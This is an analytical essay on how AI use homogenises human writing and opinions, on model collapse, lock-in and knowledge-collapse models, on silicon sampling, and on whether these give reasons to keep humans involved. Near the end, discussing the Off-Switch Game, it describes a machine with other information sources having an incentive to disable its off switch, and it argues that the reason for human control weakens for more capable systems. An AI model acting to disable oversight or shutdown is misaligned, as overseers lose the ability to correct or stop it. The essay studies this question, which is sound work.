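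The suggestions changed content as well as style. Indians who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who had AI help wrote more about family gatherings and warmth. A program's accuracy at telling Indian from American emails fell from 83 to 60 per cent once the writers had AI help. Grammar correction doesn't explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. However, the evidence for similarity is weaker than the reported figures imply, because the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each text appears in dozens of pairs.

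*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small but consistent homogenising effect across 19 such studies. The conference paper on this analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-assisted works would be more alike than a random unaided pair about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI had no effect. The effect was weaker in tasks that placed few limits on what people could write.

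Some findings suggest that using AI does not always reduce diversity. IEAI, an institute for AI ethics in Munich, cites work by Mei and colleagues (2025) in which AI contributed to collective creativity without reducing intellectual diversity. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary with AI help than without it. Newer models might also homogenise less. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) calls it unclear whether the sameness of AI output will fade as the technology matures.

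These experiments mostly measure the finished text, much of which came from the AI. In the Indian participants' essays, AI suggestions supplied about half the characters. A developer who trained on the essays would have a contamination problem, but the writers themselves might be unchanged.

### What people keep when the AI is gone

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 61 students in *When ChatGPT is gone*. All of them worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 used ChatGPT for creative tasks and the other 30 did not. Everyone worked alone again on day 7 and in a follow-up survey on day 30. In one task, the students listed unusual uses for everyday objects, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were within each group.

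| Day | ChatGPT group had access | Similarity without ChatGPT | Similarity in ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6 (average) | Yes | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group's answers were no longer better by day 7, but they were still more alike a month later. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT makes people more creative temporarily, but that its narrowing effect on their thinking lasts longer.

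If the effect were a lingering habit, it should have faded, but the difference between the groups was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7. On another measure, the two groups' answers were equally varied on day 7, and the ChatGPT group's were less varied only on day 30. Students also did the last task as a survey rather than in the lab, so some may have used a chatbot again. The study had 61 participants, so it is more a reason to run a larger one than proof of a lasting effect.

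The evidence is stronger for single words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended with data up to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. They told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

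The same team looked for this effect in public speech. They transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted, and compared words that ChatGPT overuses with words that had followed the same trend in popularity before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44 per cent above the expected level between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change in talks at machine learning conferences, although speakers often prepare those in writing.

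Yakura and colleagues' data support a more limited claim than their conclusion that human language "can no longer be treated as an independent external anchor" against model collapse. Use of "delve" fell after mid-2024, and in science and technology podcasts it ended up 15 per cent below the expected level. The team attributes this to speakers avoiding a word that the public had come to associate with AI, and to OpenAI's newer models no longer favouring it. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed popular. Words that ChatGPT underuses didn't become rarer in speech, so people seem to have added to their vocabulary without losing much from it.

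Vocabulary is also a poor guide to beliefs and wishes. Someone who starts saying "delve" may still want what she wanted before. There is less evidence on opinions, but Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with a model that favoured one view shifted people's opinions towards that view.

A person can also pass on a model's ideas in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. No detector would flag the article, even though the list came from ChatGPT. The dog-walker did the reverse when she used a chatbot to write a page containing her own prices. *RAG Collapse* acknowledges that journalists who all rely on the same top search results also repeat one another, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to write.

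### Contaminated records and changed people

Two equations show why it matters whether AI has changed only the records or also the people. Let $h$ be people's view on some question and $m$ the model's, each expressed as a number. In every round, the model learns partly from people and partly from its own earlier output, and people move a little towards the model:

$$m_{t+1}=(1-c)h_t+c\,m_t, \qquad h_{t+1}=(1-d)h_t+d\,m_t.$$

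Here $c$ is the contaminated share of the training data, and $d$ is the model's influence on people. Suppose people start at 0 and the model at 1, with $c=0.5$ and $d=0.1$. After one round, the model is at 0.5 and people are at 0.1. After two, the model is at 0.3 and people are at 0.14. The gap shrinks by 60 per cent each round, and both settle at 1/6. In general, for these starting points, both settle at $d/(1-c+d)$ as long as people's data have some weight ($c<1$).

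| Contaminated share, $c$ | Influence on people, $d$ | Where both settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0, but more slowly |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

If the model has no influence on people, contamination only slows the fall of the model's error to zero. The error halves every round when half the data are contaminated and about every seven rounds when nine tenths are. More human data can therefore outweigh contaminated records. If the model does influence people, clean data limit the damage but can't undo it. Even if a developer removes every AI-written sentence, the error ends up at 0.09, because the model has influenced the people who write the rest.

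Once an AI system and its users have settled on the same view, comparing the system's answers with theirs shows no error, and new human data contain no trace of the users' original view. An archive would still record that view, but it can't show whether people had good reasons to abandon it.

The equations leave out what people learn from sources other than the model. Suppose that in each round people also give a weight of 5 per cent to their own observations, and that these point to 0. With $c=0.5$ and $d=0.1$, both sides then return to 0, though it takes about 17 rounds to halve the remaining error. People can correct a mistaken belief about which road floods in this way. Preferences have a weaker outside source, which is people's own reactions. A user may learn from reading long answers that she dislikes them, but only if she also sees short ones.

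### The lock-in hypothesis

Observation doesn't always rescue people from a shared mistake. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied how a belief can become so dominant that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. In their model, one AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown quantity:

1. Each person takes a new, imperfect measurement in every round.
2. The AI system combines everybody's current estimates, counting each person's stated confidence at a fraction $\lambda_1$ of its face value.
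3. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI system's estimate, counting its confidence at a fraction $\lambda_2$.

People treat the AI system's estimate as independent evidence, although it consists largely of what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report back with too much confidence. Everyone still reaches the truth if $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is at most one, but if it is greater than one, they are certain to settle on a false value, even though new measurements keep arriving.

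The product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is the factor by which confidence grows in each round from people to the AI system and back. At 1.1, the weight of old evidence compounds at 10 per cent per round while new measurements add only a constant amount, so the random errors of the first few rounds eventually outweigh all later evidence. With 100 people, this happens once $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ both exceed 0.1.

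Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but how weak it is depends on how the AI system weighs its users' opinions. If it counts all of them together as a single piece of evidence, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2>1$. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI system more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

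In a further simulation, 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person, repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their views. On all four topics, the copies converged on an extreme position. This illustrates the mechanism, but language models told to trust an authority may be much more compliant than people, and the copies received no new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues' data on real users are mixed. The team analysed a year of conversations from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 chats with OpenAI's models, and measured the variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the team's main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When the team followed heavy users individually, all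 six measures showed less variety after an update, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. A new version might change what people use a chatbot for without changing their beliefs. The team describes the evidence as preliminary.

How quickly an AI system learns from its users may matter too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues analysed a system that collects people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the system updates too fast, no single weighting of its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of conditions. Slower updating makes this possible. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning in all the conditions studied.

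### When AI help weakens the reason to learn

Models of knowledge collapse, unlike the lock-in model, describe what happens if people don't bother to make measurements. *Doom Researching* (2026) summarises the mechanism proposed by Peterson, who introduced the term: language models tend to produce what is typical of their training data, people who rely on them mostly encounter that material, and what these people write is then used to train the next models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that a chatbot is becoming easier to consult than a library. Rare knowledge can therefore fall out of use even while libraries still hold it.

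In the economics working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) focus on the incentive to learn. They assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. People who make an effort to learn acquire both, and some of the general knowledge spreads to others. AI advice about a person's own situation replaces part of that effort.

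In a toy example, learning about investments takes a person 5 points of effort and improves her own decisions by 8. If everyone learns, each person also gains 4 from the general knowledge that others produce, and ends up with $8-5+4=7$. Now an AI system offers free advice worth 6. Learning would add only 2 more, which is less than the effort it takes, so everybody stops. Each person has made a sensible choice but ends up with 6 instead of 7, because nobody produces the general knowledge that used to benefit others.

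In the full model, a loss of general knowledge leads to further loss, because learning is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge to build on. If people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives, an economy can settle in either of two states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI advice makes it easier to fall into the state with none, and above a certain accuracy that is the only possible state. Welfare is therefore highest at some intermediate level of accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. If AI systems can generate some general knowledge from synthetic data, the economy keeps that knowledge even after a collapse.

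*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure how much people cut back their learning when advice improves, although their result depends on it. The paper also questions their assumptions that the kinds of knowledge are fixed and that AI can't create general knowledge. It rejects making advice deliberately less accurate as mostly infeasible, but accepts that people have too little reason to produce knowledge that others will use. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that the generations in the model never overlap and that everyone in it has the same preferences. Real populations include older people who learned without AI and can teach, and people who enjoy learning whether or not it brings them other benefits.

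People may also start learning for themselves again when advice fails them. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated people who could learn for themselves, copy others or copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. Easy copying alone left the population no better off, because copiers depend on others to notice when the world has changed. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. The population did benefit once people could relearn for themselves after a failed copy. This remedy works only when people notice the failure, as a trader does when a price turns out to be wrong. Someone reading a list of films may never find out which ones it left out.

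### Learning or distortion

None of this shows that influence is bad. People have always taken words and ideas from their tools, and Yakura and colleagues list writing, the printing press, broadcasting and the internet as earlier technologies that reshaped culture. If chatbots convince people that antibiotics don't cure colds, opinions become less varied but more accurate. In the two equations, $d$ measures how far people move towards the model, and whether they should move depends on whether they or the model was right. But developers retrain AI systems on what users go on to write, which doesn't happen with a printed book.

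On factual questions, researchers could separate learning from distortion by randomly choosing which questions a model answers correctly. If people adopted its answer 60 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, they would be using their own judgement, and their answers would still contain independent information. If they adopted it 60 per cent of the time in both cases, their answers would mostly repeat the model's.

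Preferences can't be checked against a correct answer, but random assignment can also help here. Researchers could randomly give one group a model that favours short answers and another group a model that favours long ones, let both groups see many short and long answers, and then withdraw the models. If both groups ended up with the same preference, the models had probably helped them discover what they like. If each group kept its model's preference, its feedback would reflect the model instead of the people. The experiment with "mug" and "cup" had this design, and participants adopted whichever word the chatbot used. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent long-term test on the preferences that developers train on.

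An effect that persists could be learning or distortion, because people retain good lessons as well as bad habits, so it matters which effects persist. The students in Liu and colleagues' study lost the improvement in quality but apparently kept some of the sameness. If the finding holds up, that looks more like distortion than learning. Another test would be to show people how the model's output was slanted and ask whether they stand by their new view. The decline of "delve" resembles such a test, but speakers may have dropped the word out of embarrassment rather than because they preferred another.

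Studies of AI's influence on people need a comparison group that AI hasn't influenced, and such people are becoming hard to find. People who avoid chatbots differ from users in other ways, and they still talk to users and read what they write. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word favoured by one central source spread to simulated people who had no contact with that source. A comparison of users with non-users could therefore find little difference even if AI had changed both groups.

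## Whether model collapse is a reason to keep humans involved

As long as people know and want things they didn't get from AI systems, they supply information that the systems can't produce for themselves. This suggests an argument for keeping people active that doesn't appeal to freedom or dignity:

1. AI systems should serve what people want.
2. They learn what people want from human activity, such as writing, choices and feedback.
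3. Without fresh human activity, what they have learned gets worse.
4. Human activity should therefore continue, even if agency, meaning people's control over their own lives, has no value in itself.

If the argument from model collapse worked, it could persuade people who care only about results. A company that did not value human agency would still have a reason to protect its supply of human data.

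### Who argues something like this

The first two premises are central to one well-known approach to AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out unsure what people prefer, and everything they learn about this comes ultimately from human behavior. People can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, so the machines have to keep getting information from people while in use.

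*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) supports the third premise for a reason unrelated to synthetic data. Human values change, and people would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems kept serving the old ones: "Would we want our current world run according to human prejudices of past centuries?" *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) recommends that developers collect people's preferences at regular intervals.

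In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) come closest to concluding that humans should stay involved, but for a reason other than model collapse. They argue that the alignment of societies with human interests has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If machines outcompete people in almost every role, including decision making, art and companionship, institutions lose such incentives. People could then lose their influence even if no AI system sought power.

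Kulveit and colleagues argue that participation gives people leverage, whereas the model-collapse argument is that it gives AI systems information. A state that relied on machine labour could know exactly what its citizens wanted and have no reason to provide it. The two arguments also conflict, because if AI systems got worse without people, their owners would still need people, who would keep some leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Severe model collapse would undermine that assumption. How much leverage people would keep depends on how much human data AI systems need, and several objections suggest that they need rather little.

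### What an archive is worth when wants change

Stored human data can keep a model's error bounded if the errors are random and the target stays fixed. But what people want changes, so the stored data can quickly lose its value.

Suppose people's opinions on some question have a standard deviation of 1, and the average opinion moves at random each year with a standard deviation of 0.1. After $T$ years, the variance of its movement is $0.01T$. The average of $n$ fresh answers has an error variance of $1/n$. The two are equal when $n=100/T$, so a ten-year-old archive is no better for estimating the current average than ten fresh answers, even if it holds a billion old ones.

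The archive does better if opinions tend to return to a long-run average. The last column of the table shows this case, assuming that a fifth of any departure from the average disappears each year and that the archive covers a long enough period to establish the average.

| Age of the archive | Worth in fresh answers if opinions wander freely | Worth in fresh answers if changes fade |
|---|---|---|
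| 1 year | 100 | 100 |
| 5 years | 20 | 40 |
| 10 years | 10 | 36 |
| 25 years | 4 | 36 |

Developers would have to track the same preferences for years to find out which pattern applies. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* describes such tracking as difficult and resource-intensive. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that models trained on moral choices from one period may fail to predict later decisions. But someone who answers differently a month later may have changed her mind or may have answered carelessly. Asking her a third time helps distinguish the two, because careless answers are less likely to repeat.

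Newer preferences aren't always better, so someone could still defend the archive. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), some preferences change because people learn or reflect, while others drift without leaving people better informed. If a woman's taste drifts from short answers to long ones, the archive's record of her old taste contains no mistake. But a system that relied on it would keep giving her short answers she no longer wants, which the first premise rules out.

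An outdated picture of people's values can also hold them back. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between its estimate of the user's values and her actual values. If her values change at a steady rate, the estimate is $1/\lambda$ steps behind, or ten steps when $\lambda=0.1$.

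The assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$ while she tries to adapt to changing circumstances. The model's equations imply that she ends up $1+\alpha/\lambda$ times as far behind those circumstances as she would be without it. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, the distance doubles. With a fixed archive, $\lambda$ is zero and the distance grows without limit. The user may not notice, because in this model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even if both are out of date.

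The third premise therefore still holds despite this objection, but keeping track of current opinion doesn't take many people. In the example where opinions wander freely, if a developer asked a hundred people a year and gave older answers less and less weight, it would know the average opinion about as accurately as if it had collected 160 answers that day.

### How large a panel would have to be

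A random panel of a hundred people can establish an average, but it probably won't include anyone with a very unusual view. If one person in 10,000 holds a view, the panel needs about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including someone who holds it. A random group of 40, the number of contractors used for InstructGPT, would have a 0.4 per cent chance.

Estimating how common the view is takes a larger panel. The number of people in a panel who hold the view varies by chance, by roughly its square root. To estimate the true share to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 96 people who hold the view, and so a panel of about a million.

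Covering many rare views takes fewer additional people than one might expect. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated views, each held by one person in 10,000. A panel of 30,000 would miss about 50 of them, while a panel of 100,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of missing none. Developers can reduce these numbers by recruiting from groups where a view is more common. If one in a hundred speakers of a dialect holds a view, 300 speakers are probably enough, but developers have to think of asking them.

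Even a million people is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and if developers recruited a new million each year, most people would never be recruited in their lifetime. Preserving rare views is a good reason to run much larger and more varied panels than InstructGPT's, but it doesn't require most people to take part.

A better reason to involve everyone is that people want different things for themselves. A panel can establish that, say, 40 per cent of people prefer long answers, but not whether a particular user wants one at a given moment. To serve that user, an AI system needs information from her. This gives everyone a role, but only as customers who tell a service what they want, as hundreds of millions of people already do.

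### Simulated people

Developers might not need a panel if language models could answer for people. In a method called silicon sampling, researchers give a language model a description of a person, such as "a woman in her thirties with a university degree", and ask it to answer a survey as that person would.

The method can work well for averages. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes tests on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. Simulated customers ranked the products by how much people wanted to buy them with about 90 per cent of the reliability of a repeated human survey. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites another success, in which models given two-hour interviews with real people predicted those people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as their own earlier answers did.

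Results for countries are less impressive. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that adding the country's name to the description raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52. But *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that an average of neighbouring countries, calculated without any language model, estimated the national levels more accurately.

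Simulations do worst at reproducing variety, which matters most for the tail of the distribution. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey and found that the simulated answers had only 23 to 24 per cent of the real standard deviation. If opinions followed a bell curve, about one person in 44 would be at least two standard deviations above the average. In a simulation with a quarter of the real spread, fewer than one in a quadrillion would be that far above the average.

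The exception was homosexuality, where the simulation kept about 70 per cent of the spread. The paper suggests that the models recognise homosexuality as an ongoing moral dispute in Singapore. If so, models may reproduce the disagreements that people have written about extensively and miss the less documented ones, which a developer would most need help to find.

More information about each person doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people by giving a language model their answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Simulations given only people's demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

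The correlation between people's answers and those of their twins averaged 0.20. Even with the best linear correction, a twin with that correlation would reduce the typical error in guessing a person's answer by only about 2 per cent. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so a developer who relied on them would serve those groups better. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results much.

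Simulating more people doesn't correct an error the simulations share. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes measuring a simulator by the number of real respondents it can stand in for, which depends on how closely its answers match the distribution of human ones. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were off by 0.35 standard deviations on an average outcome. They calculate that this makes the twins' average about as accurate as the average of ten people, which was also the accuracy of the ten-year-old archive.

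A simulation can match a population's average answer to every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of a population want lower taxes, 30 per cent want more public housing, and some want both. A simulated population might match both figures but include nobody who wants both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by finding each real person's closest simulated match within the same demographic group. They compared the distance to that match with the distance between real people, focusing on people whose closest match was unusually far away. A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

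| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The language models did worse than a method that draws each answer separately, ignoring the connections between a person's answers. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same human respondents. Stronger models and longer prompts narrowed the gap, and a few combinations matched or slightly beat the separate draws, but none beat the statistical model of pairs of answers. Newer language models, or models trained specifically to imitate survey respondents, may do better.

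*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that training on survey data and using interviews both make simulations more faithful, and that both draw on data from individual respondents. Simulation therefore gets more use out of human data but still needs it. Developers would also have to keep surveying some real people to find out whether a simulator had gone out of date. For minorities, simulated people are currently a poor substitute for a survey panel, although this could change.

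### Data from people without power

A government could record its citizens' purchases, messages and movements while giving them no say in anything. It would have more human data than any AI developer, and human activity would continue, as the conclusion requires, but nobody who wants to keep humans involved means this kind of involvement.

Powerless people may give worse data. If 10 per cent of a population want a reform and seven in ten of them hide it out of fear, the government will record only 3 per cent as wanting it, however many people it monitors. People also can't reveal a preference for an option they don't have. A tenant who isn't allowed to move gives no evidence about where she would like to live. If she could move, start a business or organise her neighbours, she might reveal wants that no survey designer had thought of.

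She might also discover wants of her own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that decades of research contradict the assumption that people's choices merely reveal stable preferences. People also have preferences about which motives should guide them, such as a wish to be less driven by habit. If people partly work out what they want by making decisions and living with the results, those who never decide anything have fewer settled preferences for an AI system to learn.

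This reply supports giving some people real freedom, but not necessarily everyone. A ruler who wanted good data could let a random sample of citizens live freely and apply the lessons to the rest. Covert monitoring might also reveal what people are afraid to say openly.

The reply faces a deeper problem, because simpler people are easier to learn from. If people differed half as much, a developer would need only a quarter as many answers to estimate their average with the same precision. Russell warns that social media recommendation algorithms learn to make users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to get clicks from. If accurate data were all that mattered, this manipulation would count as an improvement. Someone who objects to it has to say that people's wants should be their own, not just easy to satisfy. That objection values agency for its own sake, which the fourth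 step of the argument tried to avoid.

### Rare views that nobody should serve

The theory of model collapse defines the tail of a distribution by frequency alone, and the tail includes some false beliefs and cruel wishes. The theory therefore gives no more reason to preserve a minority's dialect than a minority's enjoyment of tormenting animals. Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems for machines that must serve more than one person.

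However, a system can record a wish without acting on it. A model that had lost all information about people who torment animals would be worse at protecting animals. An outside check can sometimes show which factual beliefs are false, but a record of those beliefs still helps a system explain to people why they are mistaken.

Deleting the bad views is also risky, because a view's rarity doesn't show whether it is bad. Many prejudices of past centuries were majority views, and the people who rejected them were in the tail. A filter based on content would do better but would still make mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rare views are cruel, and a filter removes 90 per cent of the cruel ones and 5 per cent of the others. It would delete 45 cruel views and about 48 that aren't cruel.

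It is therefore better to keep a broad record and be selective about what to act on. But more data about what people want can't determine which of their wishes an AI system should refuse. Somebody has to decide that, and the argument from model collapse doesn't establish who should.

### Answering, choosing and deciding

The argument most strongly supports the least demanding kind of involvement, answering questions. What people want changes, and neither archives nor current simulations track those changes well, so developers have good reason to keep asking real people. Developers need larger and more varied panels than a few dozen contractors, but most people never have to take part.

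Model collapse is also a fairly good reason to keep people making choices with real consequences. Answering a survey has no consequences for the person answering, while someone who spends her own money or lives with the result has a reason to think about what she wants. These choices also provide information about individuals, which a panel can't. People need real alternatives, including the option to reject everything on offer, because otherwise their choices reveal little about what they would have preferred. It doesn't follow that they need any control over the AI systems.

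The argument for giving people the authority to overrule or stop an AI system is weaker and may not last. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept human control. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting a person by 10 points and otherwise harms her by 10. If the machine acts without asking her, the expected benefit is $6-4=2$. If it lets her decide and she knows which case applies, she allows the action only when it would benefit her, and the expected benefit is 6.

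The advantage shrinks if people make mistakes. In this example, it disappears once she decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time. It also disappears if the machine can learn what she wants another way, such as from an accurate simulation of her. The paper acknowledges this limit and notes that a machine with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Today's simulations are nowhere near good enough to remove this reason for human control. But the reason weakens as AI systems get better at predicting people, so it would be weakest for the most capable systems.

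The first premise is a more direct reason to leave decisions to humans. Many people want to run their own lives, and a system that serves what people want has to let them, whether or not its data would otherwise get worse. That reason doesn't apply to people who would gladly hand everything over, and others could supply the data in their place. Kulveit and colleagues give them a reason to hesitate, which is that once institutions no longer need people, those who have handed over their decisions may be unable to take them back.
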